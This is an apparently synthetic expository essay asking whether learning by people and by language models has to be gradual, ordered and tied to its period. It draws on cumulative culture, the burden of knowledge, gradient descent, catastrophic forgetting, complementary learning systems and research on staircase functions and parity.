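# How AI systems and humans acquire knowledge, and whether learning must be gradual, ordered and tied to its time

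## How people and machines come to know things

Learning is the process by which a person, animal or machine gains knowledge or skills. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how people and animals learn, and computer scientists build machines that learn. The most widely used of these machines are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Once trained, they can answer questions, write software and solve mathematics problems.

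Until recently, nearly all the evidence about how anyone acquires a large body of knowledge came from people. People learn slowly, mostly in a certain order, within one lifetime, and from a stock of knowledge that took centuries to build. These are facts about human learning, and not necessarily about learning in general. Language models offer a partial test. If a model lacks one of these limits, the limit is not inherent to learning. Finding the same limit in a model is less conclusive, because the limit may be general or people and models may just happen to share it.

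### Four constraints

Each of the four limits makes a claim that could turn out to be false of a machine.

Knowledge comes gradually. Someone learning Japanese or the violin needs thousands of encounters with it, and each one teaches them only a little. The general claim is that any learner must build up a large body of knowledge in many small steps. A machine that could take in a whole subject at once, the way a computer copies a file, would be a counterexample.

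Learning follows an order. Children count before they multiply and multiply before they do algebra. The strong claim is that some things cannot be learned until others have been. This would be false if a machine learned just as well from the same material in random order. The weaker claim, that a good order saves time, could still be true.

A person has only one lifetime in which to gather experience, and their knowledge is lost when they die, except for what they taught or wrote down. A machine might escape either one of these limits and still be subject to the other.

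What people can know depends on when they live. This is trivially true in that nobody can read a book that hasn't been written. A more interesting claim is that even the most gifted physicist in 1850 could not have arrived at quantum mechanics, because the measurements that physicists needed it to explain did not yet exist. A machine would disprove this claim if it could derive a later period's discoveries from an earlier period's records, without the experiments in between.

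### What people inherit

People can partly get around the limit of a single lifetime by starting from what earlier people worked out. Researchers call the result cumulative culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the term to a 1993 paper by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who wanted to explain why human traditions grow more complex over generations while those of other animals do not appear to. Researchers usually compare the process to a ratchet. Someone improves a tool, others copy the improved version, and the next improvement starts from there.

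Chimpanzees also have traditions, which differ between groups. But Tennie, Call and Tomasello, in *Ratcheting up the ratchet*, argue that these traditions stay within what the species can already do, a range they call the "zone of latent solutions". Some researchers doubt that humans differ so sharply from other animals, because they see accumulation in chimpanzee tool use and in the routes that birds follow. The encyclopedia's entry attributes part of the disagreement to the lack of an agreed definition. One recent proposal is to ask whether a culture is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and more varied things, instead of asking whether it accumulates.

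The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their achievements to "collective brains", groups of people who learn from one another across generations, rather than to individual intelligence. One example is manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. South American peoples processed it in ways that removed the poison. According to Collins, in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, the Portuguese took the plant to West Africa without these methods, and centuries of cyanide poisoning followed. The harm builds up over years of eating manioc, so a single cook is very unlikely to connect it with a missing processing step. Some African groups have since developed their own methods, which are spreading slowly.

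No one person needs to hold everything a group knows. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members between them knew 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew them all. Knowledge spread out like this depends on enough people being in contact with one another. Henrich argues that larger and better-connected populations build up know-how faster, and Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports that he bases this partly on studies of traditional tools on the islands of Polynesia and Oceania. Groups can also lose know-how. Tasmania lost some of its complex tools, which Henrich attributes to a population too small and isolated to keep the skills going. That is an inference about a prehistoric population and deserves some caution.

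It is unclear how much people have to understand a technique to preserve and improve it. Copying whoever does best can preserve a good technique even when nobody knows why it works. In experiments, techniques have improved under those conditions, though the results do not rule out that causal reasoning helps. This matters for a learner that relies mainly on text, because people write down what they can put into words, and much of what a culture knows may never have been put into words.

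### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009) set out to measure the effort each generation must spend learning what earlier ones knew. Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones replies that "one must first climb up their backs", and the taller the giants, the longer the climb. Every new inventor has to acquire expertise afresh, starting from almost nothing and learning at a limited rate. As the stock of knowledge grows, the next generation can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or master a narrower area, which leaves each inventor in need of colleagues.

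To see whether inventors were doing either, Jones used the 2.1 million patents the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents do not record dates of birth, so a program looked up the names and postal codes of 224,152 inventors on a public-records website and found a unique match for about 56,000.

Among 6,541 people who first appeared in the records from 1985 on, when they were between 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Specialisation was harder to measure, so Jones looked at how often inventors changed fields from one patent to the next. He counted only those working alone, because a specialist in a large team can have patents in many fields without having mastered any of them. Across 414 technical classes, solo inventors changed fields a little more than half the time, and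 that probability fell by about 6% of its value each decade.

The age figure is the least reliable of the three. Postal codes appear only where the inventor had not yet signed the rights over to an employer, so the sample covers just 7.5% of American inventors and leans towards people who had at some point worked independently. The growth of teams is much more secure. It appears in all 36 technical fields and under every type of owner, so a change in the custom of listing names is an unlikely cause. The most persuasive evidence is that inventors studied for longer yet became more specialised. Longer study alone would be expected to broaden their knowledge, so the combination is hard to explain unless the distance to the frontier had grown.

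One finding looks wrong at first. If deep fields take more learning, people in them should start inventing later, and they hardly do. The average age at first patent sits near 29 whether the field is furniture or nuclear technology. Team size varies a great deal by comparison, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones accounts for this with a model in which the knowledge beneath a field forms a circle and each inventor learns a fraction *b* of it. If *D* is the depth of the field, the cost of that education is

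(*b* × *D*)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost rises. People drift towards whichever fields pay best for the effort, until all fields pay equally well, and at that point everyone in a generation is willing to invest the same total amount in education. With the total fixed, a field twice as deep gets inventors half as broad. Since an invention needs the whole circle, the smallest workable team is 1/*b*, rounded up: inventors who each cover 40% of a field have to work in threes. Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues reach a related picture from the side of cultural evolution. In their simulations, *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (2025), accumulating culture pushes people into specialisms that they cannot afterwards do without.

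More recent evidence supports this. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) described work by Hill and colleagues on researchers who move away from their earlier subjects. The further they move, the less impact their new work has, and this penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. Jones also quoted Einstein's 1932 complaint that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited".

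The 2008 paper allows that learning a field could become easier. A scientific revolution might simplify the field, so that newcomers have less to learn. Teaching might also improve, though Jones suspected that the rate at which one generation can pass its knowledge to the next "probably faces physiological limits". Machines do not have human physiology, but they may have other limits, depending on how they learn.

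### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what the network learns in training. Large models have many billions of weights. The network takes in text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

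The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the network, having received everything up to the last word, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01. The training program scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, about 4.6. A probability of 0.5 would have scored about 0.7, and certainty would have scored zero. The program then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight went up slightly, a quantity called the gradient, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

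new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

This is gradient descent. Each update averages over a large batch of text, and a training run makes a great many updates. The fact about Paris ends up spread across many of the network's weights, without anyone entering it, because it makes thousands of passages easier to predict.

Developers normally shuffle the text before training, so a proof about infinite series may come before a page on long division, with a recipe and a court ruling in between. They mix it because a network trained for a long stretch on one kind of material tends to lose what it learned from other kinds, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. The shuffle is not always complete, since developers choose the mixture and may change it towards the end of a run, but the text is still not arranged by subject and difficulty as school lessons are.

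A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. To make it useful, developers fine-tune it, which means more gradient descent on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates its attempts, and training makes the highly rated kinds of attempt more likely. The score may come from human judgements or from a verifier, a procedure that checks automatically whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning differs in kind from learning by reading, because the model's own attempts supply the material.

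After that, developers usually fix the weights and put the model to use. The model can work with new information that a user puts in the prompt, but this does not change the weights, so the next user's conversation starts without that information. The knowledge in the model's weights therefore stops at a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text is meant to end.

At first glance, the four constraints apply to AI models to different degrees. Gradient descent is gradual, arguably more so than human learning, since a person can learn a fact from hearing it once. The training data is shuffled, which suggests that order matters less for models than it does at school. The lifetime limit looks weakest, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied with everything the model has learned. A model seems no less tied to its period than a person is, because its training text all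 comes from before a certain date.

### One person or a civilisation

People often ask how a model's knowledge compares with "ours", which can mean either what a single person knows or what a whole civilisation knows, through its libraries, its laboratories and all the people who know how to do things. The answers to these two questions differ, and arguments about AI often switch from one to the other.

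In his 2026 talk, Jones compares a model with a single human researcher. The researcher is an expert in a small part of what is known, while a model trained on "all text", as he puts it, has ideas from every field to combine. If the burden of knowledge comes from how little one person can learn, a learner that can take in far more should carry less of it. That seems right as far as it goes, but "all text" is shorthand for the selection of writing that developers train on, and people also know plenty that nobody has written down. Jones also warns that a promising idea is often only the beginning of research, and that the remaining tasks can delay it.

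Whether something is "more than one person could manage" depends on the person. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes an earlier experiment in which 40 four-year-olds were asked to build something very tall. None came up with a tripod, though children of that age could make one after an adult had shown them. An adult working alone might be able to invent the tripod even though a four-year-old could not.

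How long it took to develop calculus, the mathematics of continuous change, depends on which work is counted. Archimedes found areas by similar methods in the third century BC. Mathematicians of the early seventeenth century, including Fermat and Cavalieri, solved many particular problems of tangents and areas. Newton and Leibniz turned these solutions into a general method in the 1660s and 1670s, but mathematicians had no satisfactory account of why the method worked until the nineteenth century. Even counted only from Fermat's generation, the work took about two hundred years. Newton and Leibniz reached the general method independently, which fits the claim in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* that innovations come out of populations and do not need a particular innovator.

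A student today learns the main results in about a year, after ten years or so of arithmetic and algebra.

A model has no such year, or even a week, because the relevant passages are scattered throughout pretraining. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a run lasts 100 days and covers ten trillion tokens, and that one token in a thousand has to do with calculus. Calculus would then take up about 2.4 hours of the run and ten billion tokens. If a thick textbook contains half a million tokens, that is equivalent to 20,000 textbooks, compared with the one or two the student got through.

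The model learns calculus far faster than the student but needs far more material. Both learned it from people who had already discovered it, so the student's year and the model's 2.4 hours aren't comparable with the two centuries that discovery took. Such a comparison would make a first-year undergraduate two hundred times faster than the mathematicians of early modern Europe. To compare a machine with the civilisation, one would have to give it only what mathematicians had in 1600 and see whether it discovered calculus.

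## Why learning in a network's weights is gradual

A language model needs thousands of textbooks' worth of calculus to learn the subject, partly because each update changes its weights only slightly. Developers could make the step size large enough for the model to learn a fact about Paris from one sentence, but they keep it small because the weights that would change also hold everything else the model has learned.

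The problem appears even in a network with two weights, which multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it should output 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0), and both weights start at 0.5. The first output is then correct and the second is 0.5 too high. One large gradient step on the second example lowers the first weight to 0, which corrects that output but reduces the output for (1, 1) to 0.5. Training on (1, 1) then raises both weights by 0.25, which corrects its output but makes the output for (1, 0) too high by 0.25, half the original error. If the two examples keep alternating, the errors keep halving and the weights approach 0 and 1, the only values that make both outputs correct.

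Full corrections work here because there are only two examples and they are consistent. A language model's training text contains an enormous number of statements, some false or in conflict with others. If training fully corrected the weights for each statement, the weights would swing towards whichever came last. With small steps, changes common to many passages add up, while changes specific to one passage mostly cancel out.

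The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the weights, so it is also reliable only near their current values. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change to the weights destroys what a network had learned.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Learning in small steps does not protect a network's old knowledge if every step trains it on new material. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit, in either order, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that add 2. Within five rounds, as French recounts, its score on the old sums had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right.

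People forget too, but less abruptly. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task closer to this one, it again forgot catastrophically.

The scoring can overstate the loss, because a network failed an item if any part of its output was too far off, even if much of the old learning survived. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and found that it was often very quick. Later researchers found other cases in which more of the old learning was lost.

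French traces the forgetting to the network's use of the same weights for everything it learns. Sharing weights also lets the network apply what it learned from one example to similar ones. Researchers can reduce the forgetting by having each item activate only a few of the network's units, so that items overlap less, but this makes the network worse at handling new examples. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of more recent work, concludes that deep networks still almost completely lack the human ability to add new skills without losing old ones. Developers shuffle the text used in pretraining because of this forgetting.

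Rats may have a similar weakness. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, and then 8 seconds after. When the interval returned to 40 seconds, they adjusted no faster than they had when it changed to 8, as if they had forgotten the first interval. Rats that had learned both intervals in the same period could switch quickly between them. This suggests that mixing helps animals as well, although an animal can be slow to change its behaviour for reasons other than forgetting.

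### A fast system that trains a slow one

If sharing weights requires slow, mixed training, it is puzzling that people can remember something after meeting it once. *EPS mid-career prize*, an account of how people learn words, gives the example of a network that has gradually learned to recognise a vocabulary of spoken words. Quickly teaching it one more word, without mixing in the old ones, would overwrite other words that use the same weights. People can learn at least some aspects of a new word quickly, so they cannot be relying on such a network alone.

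McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain has two ways of learning. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, stores a new experience at once. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, holds general knowledge and learns slowly. The hippocampus then reactivates the experience in the cortex many times, and each time the cortical connections change a little. These reactivations are mixed with other experiences, so the cortex gets something like the shuffled text of pretraining. The hippocampus can learn fast because it stores different experiences in patterns that overlap very little, but by itself it would be poor at finding what they have in common.

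Much of the evidence comes from amnesia. Surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. He could barely form new memories of events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his intelligence and older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases, memory loss reaches back 15 years or more. Patients like HM can still learn skills over several practice sessions, such as tracing a figure they see only in a mirror. They are also as good as other people at judging whether a new item belongs with a set of examples they have studied. One would expect these results if a slow system were still working without the fast one.

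The cortex must change in the time after an experience, because animals without a hippocampus can remember older material better than recent material. McClelland and colleagues cite three studies of rats and monkeys that found this. In two of them, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed at chance, and those that lost it later did much better. These results contradict a simpler explanation of the memory loss, in which the brain stores every experience twice from the start, in a strong hippocampal copy that soon fades and a weaker cortical copy that lasts. If that were right, an animal without a hippocampus should never remember older material better.

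Later models have refined the theory. In *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*, the later pathways to take over a memory learn more slowly, so they keep it for longer. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) ask why only some memories move into the cortex. An animal needs to remember a safe route to a particular water source, but also to work out what water sources generally have in common. The researchers' model suggests that moving every memory into the cortex would be a mistake.

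Existing knowledge can apparently allow the cortex to learn quickly, although the original theory seemed to imply that it always had to learn slowly. In *Schemas and Memory Consolidation* (2007), Tse and colleagues trained rats for weeks to associate flavours of food with places in an arena. The rats could then learn a new pair from a single trial, and the memory soon stopped depending on the hippocampus. Psychologists call this kind of framework of existing knowledge a schema.

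### Small steps and sudden stages

A very simple network helps explain this exception. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies networks that learn the properties of things, such as that a canary can fly, a salmon can swim and an oak has bark. Each network has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds. A network with one layer could compute the same answers, but it would learn them differently.

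The facts fall into patterns, in which a group of properties goes with a group of things. The difference between animals and plants is a strong pattern because it accounts for much of the data, and the difference between birds and fish is a weaker one. Call the strength of a pattern *s*. The network starts with almost no trace of it and has to build up an internal strength *a* until *a* equals *s*. With two layers, *a* is the product of a number *u* from the first layer and a number *v* from the second. Gradient descent on the squared error changes them at the rates

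τ × du/dt = v × (s − uv)

τ × dv/dt = u × (s − uv)

where *t* is training time and τ is a constant that gets smaller as the step size grows. If *u* and *v* start equal they stay equal, and their product follows

τ × da/dt = 2a × (s − a)

Growth is therefore slow at first, because *a* is close to zero, and slow again at the end, because little error remains. If *a* starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s × exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

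and *a* reaches half of its final value at

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1).

The table shows the share of each of two patterns that the network has learned, with τ = 1, a₀ = 0.001 and one pattern four times as strong as the other.

| Training time | Strong pattern (s = 4) | Weak pattern (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
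| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The strong pattern reaches the halfway point at about 1.04 and the weak one at about 3.45. Someone who tested the network only on the weak pattern would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid improvement, even though the training procedure never changed. This contrast is sharper when the starting value is smaller. If a₀ were a thousand times smaller, the weak pattern would reach the halfway point at about 6.9, but its rise from 10% to 90% would still take about 2.2 units of time.

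The plateau comes from having two layers. How fast each layer changes depends on the size of the other, so both change slowly when they are near zero. A network with one layer would learn fastest at the start, and every pattern would reach the halfway point at about 0.69, however strong it was.

A network can get temporarily worse at something between stages. For example, a network that can tell animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, gives a rising score to the claim that a salmon can fly. The score falls only once the network has learned to tell birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this with false beliefs that children hold without being taught them, such as that worms have bones.

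The equations depend on small steps, tiny starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. With small steps, the network processes many examples before its weights change much, so the changes reflect what the examples share. The equations can show why small steps sometimes produce sudden stages, but language models are far too complicated for them to predict when a particular model will have one.

McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen used networks of the same kind in *Integration of new information in memory* (2020) to explain how existing knowledge speeds up learning. They split a new item into the part that fits patterns the network already has and the part that needs a new pattern. The network can learn the first part quickly without reviewing old material. It has to build the second part from almost nothing, with old examples mixed in during training. If the new item resembles only birds, say,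 the old examples can be mostly birds, which greatly reduces repetition.

So a learner is slow mainly where it has to build new structure. This fits an early result, reported by French, in which McRae and Hetherington trained networks on a random sample of items from a highly regular subject, and the networks could then learn further items without catastrophic forgetting. Something similar seems to happen in language models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that they learn new facts much more efficiently when the facts relate to concepts they already have.

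### Abrupt gains in larger networks

Learning also happens in sudden stages in networks that do more than multiply and add. One example is the formation of an induction head, a mechanism that helps a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway". An induction head needs two components in different layers. One records the preceding token at each position, and the other uses these records to find the earlier "Mrs" and copy what followed.

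In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models through training. Kendiukhov writes that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at the same time as induction heads formed. Before the change, seeing more of the text reduced the models' error by less than 0.15 on the logarithmic scale used in pretraining. Afterwards it reduced the error by about 0.4, which is like multiplying the probability of the right token by 1.5. Neither component does much for this task without the other, so the plateau before the change may have the same cause as the one in the two-layer network.

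Another example is grokking, which *Grokking* (Power et al., 2022) described in small networks trained on arithmetic tables with some entries left out. The networks soon got every training entry right but did little better than guessing on the missing ones. They began to fill those in correctly only after much more training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) analyzed such a network and found that the mechanism behind the correct answers had been forming gradually while scores on the missing entries stayed flat.

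Some jumps may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number, and its accuracy on each digit improves from 80% to 90% to 99%. If its mistakes are independent, the share of completely correct numbers goes from 11% to 35% to 90%. A scoring rule that gives no credit for nine correct digits makes steady progress look like a sudden jump. Some researchers think this accounts for most of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Others have found sharp jumps even with continuous measures, so scoring is unlikely to explain all of them.

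A smooth fall in a model's average error is weak evidence that any particular ability grew smoothly. If a model acquired a thousand separate skills at different times, each of them suddenly, and each removed a thousandth of the avoidable error, the average error would appear to fall smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models do learn in discrete pieces like these, with the most frequently useful ones coming first, but this is still a hypothesis.

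### How many times a model must meet a fact

Knowledge of a single fact seems to build up more steadily. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used OLMo, a model whose developers publish copies from different points in its training. They resumed training from these copies and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, that could not have been in the earlier training data. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, and others only once. After every update, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases from the passages and from paraphrases of them.

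The probability rose soon after each appearance of the passage, then fell as training continued on other text. If the passage appeared again before the gain had disappeared, the next gain added to what was left. Forgetting slowed over time, and the model lost about as much of the gain between 10 and 100 updates after an appearance as it did between 100 and 1,000.

Raising the model's probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.5 increases its natural logarithm by about 3.9. If each appearance of the fact left a lasting gain of, for illustration, 0.1, the model would need 39 appearances. If the appearances were so far apart that each gain vanished before the next appearance, no number would be enough. Chang and colleagues think this is why models do badly on rare facts, however long they train. They estimated the longest gap that still lets gains build up by extending their forgetting curves, so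 its exact length is uncertain.

The gap depends on how developers train the model. When the researchers cut the number of text sequences in each update from 2,048 to 128, the model forgot faster and the estimated gap, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter. Repeating a passage word for word raised the probability more than paraphrasing it did, but the model forgot repeated passages faster. The two methods had similar results by the end of the experiment.

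Given the work on schemas, it is surprising that a copy of the model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than one that had trained on 170 billion. A model with 7 billion weights did gain more than one with 1 billion. One possible explanation is that even the earlier copy had learned most of the general patterns relevant to such a passage, and the remaining details were arbitrary. For example, knowing more about real governments does not make it easier to guess who reformed an imaginary one.

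Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model can store in total. They trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing each person's takes about 16 bits.

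When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, the models could store about 2 bits per weight, so a birth date would take up about eight weights. With 100 appearances, they could store about 1 bit per weight. Filling a model to these levels takes that many exposures per fact, but a model with spare capacity might learn a particular fact from fewer. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that a well-known fact, such as the capital of the United States, would appear a million times in one pass through a large collection of web pages.

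Models need more exposures to learn a fact when the training data also contains irrelevant text. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge from 100 exposures per fact as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, because the models learned without further instruction that the marked text was worth storing.

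### Whether people learn in the same way

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, an unpublished draft, argues that the success of AI supports a gradual, error-driven account of human learning. The account belongs to associationism, an old family of theories on which people and animals learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. One influential version, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, comes down to

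change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what the animal expected)

A dog that hears a bell before each meal learns a lot from the first few meals and less from later ones, because it comes to expect the food. Gradient descent also makes small corrections in response to errors, and Rescorla later remarked on how closely it resembles this kind of conditioning.

Networks that learn by gradient descent can now write essays, generate images and beat people at chess, though critics once said that this kind of learning was too weak to explain human thought. Rothschild quotes Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were principled reasons why such networks could not account for "structured thinking and one-shot learning". Rothschild thinks people give too much credit for this progress to faster hardware and more data. Researchers also had to find a way to turn each task into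 prediction with correction. A language model predicts the next token, an image generator predicts the random noise added to a picture, and a chess program predicts how promising a position is.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has objected that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", meaning that animals do not get correct answers to learn from. Rothschild agrees that nobody gives animals labelled examples. But an animal that predicts what will happen next finds out a moment later whether it was right. There is also evidence that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, tracks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got.

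Rothschild concludes that if today's AI systems turn out to be useful models of human learning, they are evidence that people learn through a gradual mechanism that works in much the same way across subjects. He accepts that these systems also depend on carefully designed architectures, and that gradual training can produce a system that then reasons quickly and flexibly. Their success also does not rule out inborn biases in how people learn about number, space or other agents.

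The argument works well against the claim that gradual learning is too weak. It gives less reason to think that people learn this way, since two different mechanisms can produce the same ability, and the machines train on far more data than any person encounters. Carruthers's point about one-shot learning still partly holds for what a model keeps in its weights. In the experiments with OLMo, what the model gained from a single passage faded as training continued. People can remember a fact they have met only once, and the evidence from amnesia suggests that they need the hippocampus to do so. If AI is a guide to human learning, gradient descent is a better model of the cortex, which learns slowly, than of the whole brain.

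## Whether some things must be learned before others

Developers shuffle the text that a language model trains on, and the model learns both arithmetic and calculus from it, so nobody has to present arithmetic first. The model might still have to learn arithmetic first, and learn little from the passages on calculus until then. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows exactly which ideas calculus depends on. Researchers have therefore studied small artificial tasks in which they can choose which skills depend on others.

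### A task with steps and one without

Suppose a network receives 100 numbers, each of them randomly 1 or −1. It has to learn an output that depends on only three of these inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and nothing marks them out from the other 97. In one version of the task the output is the product

x₁x₂x₃

which computer scientists call a parity, because it depends only on whether the number of −1s among the three is even or odd. In the other version the output is

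x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

This formula is longer, but a network learns it much more easily. When x₁ is 1, the output averages 1 across all values of the other inputs, and when x₁ is −1, it averages −1. Gradient descent can therefore distinguish x₁ from the other inputs. At first x₂ has no such effect, since the output averages zero whether x₂ is 1 or −1. But once the network takes x₁ into account, the effect of x₂ becomes detectable. Among examples where x₁ is 1, the output averages 2 if x₂ is 1 and 0 if x₂ is −1. The effect of x₃ then becomes detectable in the same way.

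The product alone gives no such hints. Its average is zero for either value of x₁, and it is still zero when x₁ and x₂ are both fixed. The network has to find all three inputs together, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three from 100.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) named the easier kind of function a staircase because each term adds one input to an earlier term. They trained the same network on two tasks with 30 inputs. It learned a staircase of ten terms almost perfectly, in order from the shortest term to the longest. It made no real progress when the task was only the product of the same ten inputs. Nobody had arranged the examples by difficulty, so the order came from the task itself.

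Many functions have some of the steps but not all. To cover these, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, defined a number called the leap. Put the terms of a function in whatever order keeps the jumps smallest, and count how many new inputs each term adds. The leap is the largest of these counts. With *d* inputs, they conjecture that the total training time grows as

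d^max(leap, 2)

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of updates grows as d^max(leap − 1, 1), and each update takes about *d* operations. With 100 inputs, this gives the following.

| Output | Leap | Updates | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10² | 10⁴ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 10² | 10⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |

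These estimates leave out constants, so they show how running time scales but don't predict it for any particular network. Still, adding one intermediate term to the product of six inputs cuts the estimate by a factor of a million. A small gap doesn't raise the estimate, which is the same for the function that skips x₁x₂ as for the full staircase.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture only for certain functions, two-layer networks and inputs that follow a bell curve. They also ran an experiment with 100 inputs, each 1 or −1, on a function with leaps of up to five. The error fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, much as it does in the simple networks that learn one pattern after another.

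### Finding the answer by algebra

It would be natural to conclude that x₁x₂x₃ is a hard idea with easier ideas as its prerequisites. But there is a way of finding it that needs no easier ideas at all. Write 0 in place of 1, and 1 in place of −1. Multiplication then turns into addition with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0, because two minus signs cancel. Let s₁ be 1 if the output depends on the first input and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the others. Every example now supplies an equation

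s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + s₁₀₀b₁₀₀ = y

where the b's are the rewritten inputs and y is the rewritten output. There are 100 unknowns, so slightly more than 100 examples are normally enough to solve for them, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out. The method is the elimination that students learn for simultaneous equations.

Elimination takes roughly d³ operations, or a million here, which is no fewer than the estimate for gradient descent. But it needs only about 100 examples, while gradient descent needs about 10,000. The number of operations also doesn't grow with the length of the product. For a product of ten inputs, elimination still takes about a million operations, while the leap formula gives 10²⁰ for gradient descent.

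In principle, even 100 examples are more than necessary. Each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so a learner that could check all 161,700 combinations would need only about 18 examples, plus a few to be safe. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a general figure on the order of *k* log *n* examples for a parity of *k* inputs out of *n*.

So the need for steps comes from the learning method. Gradient descent works with averages over examples, and for a parity those averages are nearly the same whichever inputs determine it. Elimination instead combines individual examples. Even a small change to gradient descent can help. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) found that training on the same batch of examples twice overcomes the leap limit for many functions, at least when the inputs follow a bell curve.

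Elimination is still not a replacement for gradient descent, because real text contains many errors and a few wrong outputs among the examples can ruin the equations. Gradient descent averages over examples, so it can tolerate some errors.

### Supplying the missing steps

A teacher can also make a parity learnable by giving the answers to intermediate questions. To find the product of eight inputs, for example, a network can first multiply them in four pairs, then multiply the four results in two pairs, and then multiply the last two numbers. Each of these seven problems involves only two numbers. By the leap formula, learning the product of eight out of 100 inputs all at once would take about 10¹⁶ operations, while learning a product of two takes about 10⁴.

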